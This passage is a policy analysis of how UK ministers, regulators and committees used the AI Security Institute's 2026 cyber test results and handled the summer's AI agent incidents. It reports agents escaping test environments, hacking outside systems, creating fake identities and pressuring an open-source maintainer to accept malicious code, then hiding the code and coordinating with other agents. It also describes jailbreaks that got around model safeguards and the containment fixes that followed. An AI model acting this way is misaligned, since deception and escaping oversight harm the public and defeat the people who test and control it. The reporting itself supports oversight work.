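A month later the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which estimated how fast these abilities were growing. It used the same measure as the *Trends Report*, the length of task a model can complete, and called this the model's time horizon. But it required a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes about 80% of the time.

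In February 2026 staff had estimated internally that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November they had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Over a year, the horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its length at the slower rate and about 5.9 times at the faster one.

Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. The institute wrote that it was "unclear" whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend, partly because its tests were becoming too easy. Only six of the tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, so staff could not tell how long a task it could manage. They had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget for the network test, to keep the results comparable with those of older models. Without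 that limit, the success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

The human times are also uncertain, because staff had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Still, the pre-Mythos figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was removed from the calculation. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tests of METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. The acceleration is therefore much better established than the exact doubling time.

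By May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos, which took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10, the same as the earlier Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests and said Anthropic's selected partners had received the stronger of two versions. The result ministers cited in April therefore probably understated the abilities of the model those partners already had.

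### What ministers told businesses

Two days after the institute published the April results, Liz Kendall, the science secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. The description was fair, because Mythos had completed an attack that no earlier model could finish.

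Their other figure, that the institute assessed frontier capabilities to be "doubling every 4 months", was less exact. The institute's February estimate, still unpublished when they wrote, was 4.7 months. They may have rounded it down, or seen a newer figure that took account of Mythos. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with roughly sixfold at 4.7 months, and the letter's recipients could not check which was right.

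They also did not mention that nobody had defended the simulated network. The omission did little harm here, because they were asking businesses to fix exactly the weaknesses that the test network had. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, companies to get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and everyone to follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They acknowledged that these were "the same cyber hygiene measures" the government recommended against ordinary attacks.

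Jarvis made less use of the institute's results a week later, at the government's annual cyber security conference in Glasgow. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, said that "in testing" Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, but did not say that this was Anthropic's own result. Shortly afterwards he said that the "world leading" institute had tested Mythos, without saying what it found. A listener could easily have credited the institute with a discovery it had not reported.

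Kendall came closer to saying this outright on 28 April. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), she told a defence think tank that Anthropic had announced that Mythos could discover new vulnerabilities and that the institute had "tested and verified those claims". The institute had confirmed that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in systems built for testing, but had listed the discovery of flaws in real systems among its subjects for future study.

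She also applied the doubling time to "AI model capabilities" in general, although the institute had measured it on cyber tasks. She said that if the trend continued, by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what takes software engineers weeks. METR's results give some support to her claim about software, but the institute warned in May that its curve was "not a future prediction". In the same speech she rejected calls to pause AI as a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests.

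### What regulators did with the result

Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services on 21 April. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited the institute's evaluation but described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, where ministers had written "substantially". The institute had used neither word. It reported "continued improvement" on the single-skill challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks, so Ofcom's wording fits the first set of results and the ministers' wording fits the second.

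Black told the operators to assess and act on the risks from frontier models, in line with their existing security duties, and said Ofcom would check on their progress. This is the best example of Lloyd's January argument that the institute's findings can reach regulators with the power to act on them. But Ofcom's letter went to companies that might be attacked and placed no duty on the companies that build the models.

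The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority issued similar advice to financial firms in May. They wrote on the FCA website that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber security, at greater speed and lower cost. They did not cite the institute or any other tester for this claim. They added that the note was "not intended to introduce new expectations".

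Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, was calmer than the ministers. He did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the new models were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more vulnerabilities, according to Black Country Radio's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*. If he was right, basic precautions were a sensible response. They also work against any attacker's model, including one whose developer ignores British law.

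In April, ministers gave a test result as their reason for asking businesses to act. But when an MP asked about developers, Narayan did not mention Mythos, the obvious example, in his written answer on compulsory assessments of dangerous AI, which he gave on the day of Kendall's speech.

### The Commons, 20 May

Narayan answered MPs' questions a week after the institute published its new doubling time. In Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), neither he nor any MP who asked him about AI quoted the figure.

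Iqbal Mohamed, who had led December's debate on AI safety, asked whether relying on voluntary commitments through the institute was "insufficient" and what the government would do to bring in enforceable international standards. Narayan replied that regulations already applied to AI at the point of use, that a new policing Act let ministers bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content, and that the institute put Britain at the international frontier. He also said there were "some voluntary requirements on top of that", but he named no requirement for developers to let the institute test their models.

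Anneliese Dodds then said that the institute's testing before release had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. This was a weaker example than Mythos, because ministers had refused in January to say whether xAI had given the institute access, so the tests may never have taken place. It is still fair to criticise voluntary testing for leaving this uncertain. Narayan said that many of the images were already illegal and that discussions about further policy were continuing.

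Sir Oliver Dowden, a Conservative former deputy prime minister, asked the question closest to the institute's findings. He said frontier models were getting much better at identifying software vulnerabilities. He asked what contact the government had with their developers, particularly Anthropic, and whether it would change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in response.

Narayan praised the institute as "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released models, including Anthropic over Mythos. He said ministers had brought data centres within the bill's scope because of the cyber risks they face, and would keep the matter under review. Dowden had asked whether the new evidence called for another decision, but Narayan was defending an earlier one. MPs had given the bill its second reading in January, three months before the Mythos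 results.

The Liberal Democrat spokesperson, Victoria Collins, asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan replied that ministers had delivered 75% of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and that Britain was "firing on all cylinders", but he did not mention the bill.

None of these MPs mentioned GPT-5.5, although it would have supported the case for a law. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, but within weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did as well on the simulated network as the Mythos version the institute had tested in April. Anthropic's caution had therefore delayed public access to a comparable model only briefly. A defender of the voluntary approach could answer that OpenAI released its model with safeguards, but that argument depends on how good the safeguards are.

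### The Lords, 16 June

By June the debate had moved on to two newer Anthropic models, the restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. The US government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw both. One peer said the government had given the company less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen, and the minister said the models were now unavailable worldwide, including in the United States.

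The minister said that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before release, and that this access had helped identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief. A peer asked whether the government would have the institute draw up red lines for AI systems used in Britain and put them in the promised AI bill. The minister replied that developers respected the institute, which was why it had early access, and that the government was helping existing regulators take account of AI. She did not say whether there would be red lines.

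Another peer cited the early access in asking for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent the launch of a dangerous model. He said the institute had found ways around the safeguards on both models before their launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released "the model" regardless.

If his account is right, the testers used their access to find a serious fault but had no power over what happened next, which is what supporters of a law had been warning about since 2023. The minister said that the institute had tested the models, that the government had advised companies on protecting themselves, and that sector regulators were best placed to understand the risks in their own fields. She did not dispute his account, nor did she say that Anthropic had fixed the faults, which would have been the best defence of voluntary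 testing.

That advice could help a company resist a cyber attack, but it would not stop a chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions. When another peer later asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was dealing with a jailbreak in Fable, the minister spoke of the institute's "great relationships with frontier developers" and said it gave them feedback and published its findings.

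### Access, findings and policy

Ministers often described the institute's access, then its findings, then government action, as if each followed from the one before, but each needs separate evidence.

The claim about access was true, and the access was an achievement, since few bodies outside Anthropic had tested these models early. But it was temporary, and in September Anthropic declined to let the institute test the next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) noted that the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 even though that model, too, was restricted to selected US organisations, and asked what had changed. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter at Prime Minister's Questions. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Andy Burnham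 agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it "also could be the source of solutions".

The evidence about Mythos Preview was strong and public. In June, however, the minister was discussing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and she described no results for either. The peer who wanted a law cited the only finding in the exchange.

Guidance changed more than any other part of policy. The letters from ministers and Ofcom followed directly from the April tests and repeated an existing message to company boards more urgently. However, some guidance came before the Mythos results. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* had already introduced joint advice for defenders from the institute and the NCSC.

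The effect on funding is harder to establish. At the Glasgow conference, Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience and a voluntary pledge for companies to take basic precautions. According to the UK government press release, the money would go through existing schemes over three years. Lloyd had already written to more than 180 leading businesses about the pledge, and officials had consulted more than 500 organisations on the wider National Cyber Action Plan. Ministers were probably preparing much of this package before they heard of Mythos, which then gave them a good occasion to announce it. They promised to publish the plan in the summer but had not done so by mid-July, according to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026).

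Jarvis also invited AI companies to help build a national system of AI-powered cyber defence. A week later Narayan told an MP that the government was still considering "a range of options" (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). PoliticsHome found that the cyber security industry liked the government's response to Mythos, although details of the defence project were unclear. In July the NCSC and the science department set out what Futurescot called a "vision" for using frontier AI to detect and respond to attacks across the country.

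The tests had led to no new law by the end of the summer. On the day of the Lords exchange, MPs debated amendments to the cyber bill that would have let ministers shut down an AI system in an emergency and required data on incidents involving AI to be sent to the institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Two months later, UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) included an amendment from Baroness Kidron to find out whether the bill covered large language models.

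## The agent incidents of summer 2026 and the government's response

Until the summer of 2026, the institute had reported on what AI agents could do to simulated networks. Then agents being tested at OpenAI and at the institute acted against real targets, and Anthropic found that its models had done the same. Ministers had to explain these incidents, one of which had happened inside government, and say whether a law was needed in response.

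### Agents on the open internet

In July several OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They had got past the limits of their test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the AI minister.

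Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission. In each, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. They missed the fourth, which dated from January, until August, when they were gathering transcripts for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

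The institute's staff wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with a model, so they connected their agents to the internet, let them download tools and switched off the developers' filters against cyber attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent did something to real people or organisations that the testers had not authorised. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

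In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same task. Later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

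On 28 July an alert showed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is not a reliable estimate of the model's general rate of misbehaviour, because all the runs came from one exercise and some agents built on what others had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. The institute acknowledged that this mistake did not fully explain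 what happened, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

### What the institute changed, and what it found later

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. With help from the NCSC, it made three changes, which it described on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened control over internet access, which staff must now justify each time, introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and began designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. By 1 October, it was able to resume most of its testing.

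The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Ministers had for a year cited its voluntary testing as a reason not to legislate, and that testing had now put members of the public at risk. The institute published its report a week after the alert.

Later research suggested that this was more than a lapse in security. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

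Better containment keeps such a model away from the public during a test, but does not change what the model does when a customer gives it internet access and a difficult job. AISI (2026) made a similar point, calling secure test environments essential but adding that people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks. Newer models were not clearly better either. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of attack in simulations more often than the company's previous models.

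### The statement of 7 September

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the government's account in a written ministerial statement, so MPs could not question him on it at the time. In the statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he cited one of the institute's test results, that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He was more careful than his colleagues had been in April, because he rounded the figure correctly and applied it only to cyber tasks.

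He listed the institute's incident alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic. In each case, he wrote, the agent alone had decided how to carry out a task set by people. One agent had used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days.

Narayan's account was accurate but milder than the institute's. The institute had written that it had never before seen risks around autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting. Narayan wrote that some agents had tried to get people to take actions the agents' operators had not intended. He did not mention deception or the fake identities.

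He then put the incidents "in context", saying that all of them had happened in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced and some after mistakes in setting up the test. He said that existing security practice, as the NCSC advised, together with comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

Narayan's claim is plausible for most of the cases. Anthropic's models should never have had internet access, and the institute could have restricted the access it provided. The claim is less convincing for the agent that broke out through an unknown vulnerability, because nobody can fix a flaw they do not know about. Monitoring might have caught that agent in time, but "almost certainly" is a strong claim. The institute had also described open internet access and disabled filters as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations", so leading testers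 were evidently not following the practice Narayan had in mind. The only NCSC advice on AI agents that he named was from August, after the institute's incident.

Narayan offered the claim as reassurance, but it is also an argument for a law. If known precautions would have prevented the incidents, two leading developers and a government institute had failed to take them voluntarily. Governments often make precautions compulsory for this reason. A minister could answer that organisations learn from their mistakes faster than Parliament can legislate, and the institute did change its practices within about two months. Narayan did not say what the developers had changed.

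The incidents also exposed a problem with the policy of regulating AI at the point of use. These agents did their damage during testing and development, before any hospital or bank used them, so hospital or bank regulators would have had no reason to be watching. However, the law Peter Kyle planned in 2024 would probably not have prevented the incidents either, because it would mainly have made developers' existing testing agreements binding. A law aimed at this problem would have to cover how developers contain their models internally and whom they must tell when containment fails.

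Narayan listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological risks and one to build a government team for incidents involving AI agents. He also mentioned NCSC guidance; Cyber Shield, a planned national system of AI-powered defence; £210 million for the security of public services; and the £90 million for the wider economy that Dan Jarvis had announced in April. Ministers would also consider whether to strengthen security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code of practice to deal with autonomous AI, using evidence from the institute.

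Narayan used the institute's test result and the incidents to justify spending on defence and reviewing guidance, although at least some of the money predated the incidents. He proposed no new duty on developers and did not mention the frontier AI bill. He also wrote that the institute's work "continues", but did not tell Parliament that its riskiest cyber tests were still on hold.

### A law for the organisations under attack

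The only legislation on Narayan's list was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require organisations that run critical services, such as health, energy and transport, to identify and manage threats to their computer systems, including attacks that use AI. By the autumn the bill was in the Lords.

The cyber bill would put duties on a hospital that an AI agent might attack, while the frontier AI bill would have put them on the company that built the agent. As ministers described it in September, the cyber bill would not require a developer to keep a model securely contained, report its escape or let anyone test it.

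Narayan's own account gives a reason to doubt that protecting possible victims is enough. He wrote that in each incident the organisations affected "had met cyber security standards in their jurisdictions". If so, a capable agent can get into systems whose owners have followed the rules. The bill is still worth passing, because it may set higher standards than the ones that failed and would help against attackers whose models are beyond the reach of British law. But it does not make duties on developers unnecessary.

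### The chair's letter

Onwurah had written to Narayan on 4 September, three days before his statement. She asked what the Hugging Face incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework, what rules existed for reporting such incidents, whether those rules were adequate, and how confident the government was in developers' own testing before release. She also asked whether "current voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies remain sufficient" or whether ministers were considering statutory requirements. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

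The House of Commons letter also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic, which makes frontier models, while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. He had also written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which advised ministers on how to regulate such models. Onwurah asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the chair withdraw from particular decisions.

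In his statement to the House, Narayan assessed what had caused the incidents, but did not describe any rules for reporting them or say whether voluntary commitments were still enough. His view that existing practice would have prevented the incidents suggests that he thought organisations needed to follow good advice more closely, rather than obey a new law. Onwurah had asked him to choose between these two approaches, but he did not do so in the statement.

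### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

Pressure for a law grew over the following weeks. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, attributes some of it to the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. There were also reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The Guardian had reported that the government's earlier work on compulsory testing had lapsed. In late September Narayan told Fortune that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

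At the Labour Party conference he argued that Britain had, in effect, already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

The legal part of this argument is weak. Breese reports that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. A developer that uses other people's work without permission risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from breaking a ban.

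Even if Narayan was right about the law, his argument would not count against the bill Labour had promised, because developers can train a model abroad and offer it to people in Britain. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI, it dropped its claim over training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK. Both models that misbehaved in the institute's tests came from American companies, and obstacles to building a model in Britain do not affect them.

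The argument also did not use the institute's findings, and its strength did not depend on whether any agent had ever left a test environment.

### Inspectors and the law

On 12 October Narayan set out his approach at greater length in a speech at Imperial College London. He began with the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Britain therefore created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued from this that protecting people takes "more than simply passing new laws", because government also needs institutions with the expertise to act. He later praised the AI Security Institute as one of them.

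Narayan was right that a law is not much use without inspectors. But the factory inspectors had laws to enforce, and the Factory Act of 1833 let them enter a mill without its owner's consent. The institute has far more staff than the first inspectorate, but it has no such law to enforce and tests models only when their developers consent.

He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and added that "we won't look to law alone". As evidence that the government acts when harms emerge, he cited the ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent and the planned social media ban for under-16s, both of which concern the use of finished products. In the Cabinet Office press release, he said the developers of the most powerful systems should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. This was a request, and it would not have prevented the summer's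 incidents, which happened during testing and development.

Narayan did not play down the danger. He said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyber attack like the recent breach of Australia's health system, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the written statement he made the same day, told Parliament that the government would:

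- extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, after two pilots found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments;
- plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm;
- consider strengthening the rules in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance so that organisations identify and report near misses;
- explore how British expertise in hardware could help to check developers' claims about their systems.

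He also wrote that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology. Sunak had said much the same in 2023. But keeping the institute's access to models before release had taken weeks of talks with those companies and the US government. He named only one of the models now being tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and none from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Narayan's plan for the cyber bill was the closest he came to a new legal duty. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that there would be amendments on serious incidents, near misses and loss of control, but in his statement to Parliament, Narayan promised only to consider proposals.

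Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the effect of a reporting duty would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident". If only essential services had to report, a hospital would have to disclose that an agent had broken into its network, but the developer whose agent did it might not. Baker also pointed out that a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. She said an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal had taken months to detect and disclose.

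### The institute's paper on standards

On the same afternoon, the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its first view of the technical standards that developers need, to contribute to a commitment Andy Burnham had made at the United Nations in September. The paper said that progress in AI had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk", and that risks were now appearing earlier, "during AI development itself". Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described the paper as guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate their models.

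Risks that appear during development are an argument for rules at that stage, but the institute drew no conclusion about the law. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to help establish good practice that might later inform formal standards.

This was a proper limit for a body without regulatory powers. The work could still make a law easier to write, because drafters could refer to agreed standards. But ministers could also use it as another reason to wait, this time until the standards were ready. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

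### How far the position moved

The government's position on the cyber bill changed. On 7 September Narayan presented the bill as already under way and suggested looking again at codes and guidance. Five weeks later he was considering changes to the regime to address near misses and loss of control. If Parliament also agreed to the inspection and testing powers that Smith reported in October, the government would gain some of the power over developers that supporters of a frontier AI bill had wanted, though by another route.

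The summer's incidents probably contributed to this change. Narayan attributed the possible amendments to the speed of AI's advance, and in the same statement he warned of agents that act beyond their instructions. The institute's evidence was only part of the reason, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents and the attacks on foreign governments also supported the change. The September dispute over access probably contributed too.

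The government's position on the frontier AI bill barely changed. Narayan's statement that "We will legislate wherever necessary" repeated what a minister had told the Lords in July, under the previous prime minister, and what Lord Leong had said in February. Narayan still did not say what would make a law necessary.

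## The Commons business committee's call for an AI safety law, November 2026

In her House of Commons letter in September, Chi Onwurah asked whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Narayan left the question open in his statement three days later. Another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, answered it on 18 November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten critical gaps in Britain's AI safety framework and argued that new laws would have to help close them.

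Labour holds seven of the committee's eleven seats, including the chair's, held by Liam Byrne, so ministers could not attribute the criticism to the opposition. The committee had also struggled over the summer to get a meeting with the institute's director.

On 22 September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published invitations to four developers, with a list of possible questions (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). One question was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. The next day, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and enclosed an article he had written for the Times.

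The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard eleven witnesses on the afternoon of 13 October. Its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four researchers first, including former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of the four developers, and finally Henry de Zoete of the institute with two senior officials. The next day, Byrne said officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's report was ready for printing four weeks after the hearing. It is the first of a series, and the committee intends to keep the inquiry open.

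### The ten gaps

In the MPs' view, Britain lacks:

1. definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk;
2. legal powers to get access to models;
3. independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. sufficient controls on how developers train, contain and use models before release;
5. evidence of safety before a model's release;
6. compulsory reporting of incidents;
7. powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
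8. sufficient safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. adequate rules on liability and redress;
10. sufficient protection for whistleblowers.

The second, sixth and seventh correspond to a single sentence in the summary, where the MPs say that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that a developer will give testers access to a new model, disclose an incident, or act when it disagrees with the public body about a model's safety.

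A legal power of access would deal with the first of these only if Parliament wrote it carefully. A law that required only "access" could give the testers less than some companies now give them voluntarily. Parliament can specify which version of a model the testers get and for how long, but it would struggle to compel the developer's engineers to be frank.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing the day before the committee published, drew a different lesson from the September dispute over access. They thought the institute could no longer take early access for granted and should develop work that depends on it less. That may be prudent for the institute, but it does not help with the committee's problem, because if the testers turn to other work, someone else still has to examine the models before release.

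Verification, the third gap, requires more than access to a model. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches nearly every attempt by an agent to leave a test environment. A tester with only the model could not check this. She would also need the monitoring logs, the definition of an attempt, and some way of finding the attempts that the monitoring missed. Byrne later gave a real example in a hearing with the prime minister, saying that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

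Private firms could do some of this checking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute help set the requirements for firms that test AI in sensitive settings, and that the UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing bodies, approve the firms that meet them. The Business and Trade Committee also thinks Britain could lead the world in exporting AI assurance, citing its April evidence session, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), at which the computer scientists Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall appeared. But a firm that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient with them, so accreditation would need to cover the firm's independence as well as its skill.

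The fifth gap concerns the burden of proof. At present the developer decides whether to release a model, and the institute looks for dangers in whatever time it has. If the law required evidence of safety first, doubt would count against release. The MPs call for "safety-proof evidence", which, taken literally, no developer could supply. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so requiring proof that none exists would amount to a ban on new models. The law would change little if it only required a document describing the company's own tests. Closing this gap therefore depends on closing the first one, on acceptable risk, which is a political decision that testing can't settle.

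Incident reporting is easier to define. In their September questions, the MPs listed deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and evidence that human control may be failing. All four describe what a model did rather than the damage it caused, so a developer would have to report near misses. The committee said it would assess the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against the evidence it heard on this point. That bill mainly places duties on possible victims, who may not know whose agent attacked them or what it had been told to do.

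The power to stop a model is the most intrusive on the list. In June a peer told the Lords that Anthropic had released a model after the institute found ways around its safeguards. If so, this was the kind of disagreement the committee describes, and under the voluntary arrangement the company's judgment prevailed. A regulator that could halt deployment might seldom need to, since developers would have a reason to fix faults first. The power could also do harm if a regulator misread test results. The institute ran its April cyber tests on a network that nobody was defending, and a regulator who took such a result as a measure of real-world danger could block a useful product. Even a justified halt would be disruptive if thousands of businesses already relied on the model.

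No one can halt an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator would have to act before release. This is why the eighth gap needs separate treatment.

The other gaps concern the institute less directly. The fourth covers the stage at which the summer's agents escaped. On liability, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had found in September that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass responsibility on to the organisations that use their systems. Whistleblowers matter to any inspector because people outside a company often do not know what to ask for. The business committee had just heard from people who had left their companies over safety.

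### What the committee took from the institute

The MPs call the institute an "internationally recognised centre of expertise" and its work "invaluable", but their summary quotes none of its test results. They cite oral evidence from witnesses for their central claim about danger, that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". They cite the head of MI5 on hostile actors' interest in using AI for attack methods and biological weapons. They also mention that agents have broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, but they do not name the companies.

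The committee drew on people from the institute as well as on its reputation. De Zoete represented it on the last panel. Geoffrey Irving, who appeared on the first panel, had been its chief scientist before he co-founded an organisation called Resolution. As a former member of staff, Irving can speak more freely than a serving official about what voluntary access is like, though he no longer speaks for the institute.

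The two arguments for an AI safety law depend on different evidence. The first is that the state should control how companies release models because the models can break into networks or help with dangerous biology. The second is that the state should have a right to test models because testing currently requires the companies' consent, which they can withdraw.

Test results are relevant to the first argument but barely to the second. Even if every model had failed every cyber test so far, a developer could still refuse to submit its next model, although fewer people would care. The first argument does not justify a law without the second. Ministers could reasonably give businesses security advice based on April's result on Mythos Preview. Justifying a duty on developers also requires showing that they will not control the danger well enough without one.

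On the institute, the committee relies mostly on the second argument, which I think most readers of the record would agree is the stronger one.

Test results go out of date within months, whereas the institute's lack of powers has not changed since 2023. A weakness of the argument is that cooperation may usually work even though it is not guaranteed. Few refusals are on the public record, partly because ministers will not disclose them, and the best-documented failure, the September interruption, was over within weeks.

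In January Lloyd had defended voluntary testing by citing its achievements. The MPs agree that cooperation made the work possible, but they limit that claim to the past with the word "Hitherto".

The committee also makes an economic case, citing OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. It argues that Britain will get this only if people trust AI, and that the recent incidents have damaged that trust. Peter Kyle reasoned in much the same way when he renamed the institute in 2025, but he concluded that it should concentrate on security, while the committee concludes that Britain needs rules. The OECD figures do not help to choose between these conclusions, because they estimate what AI might do for productivity without comparing countries that have a frontier AI law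 with those that do not.

### Keeping the tester and the regulator apart

The law would need a body to demand access, read incident reports and order a developer to stop. The MPs point out that AISI "is not a regulator". In their view, research institutions inform decisions about risk, and the government, which is accountable to Parliament, makes them. Under that division, a regulator would hold the legal powers and AISI would supply it with technical evidence.

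The reason for the division is largely practical. The institute's work has depended on companies' cooperation and on its ability to recruit, and the committee wants both "protected and strengthened". A developer's engineer can now tell a tester about a weakness without starting an enforcement case. If the tester could also fine the company, the company's lawyers would want to sit in on such conversations. The other reason is constitutional, since how much risk the public should bear is not a technical question, and voters cannot remove a research director who judges it badly.

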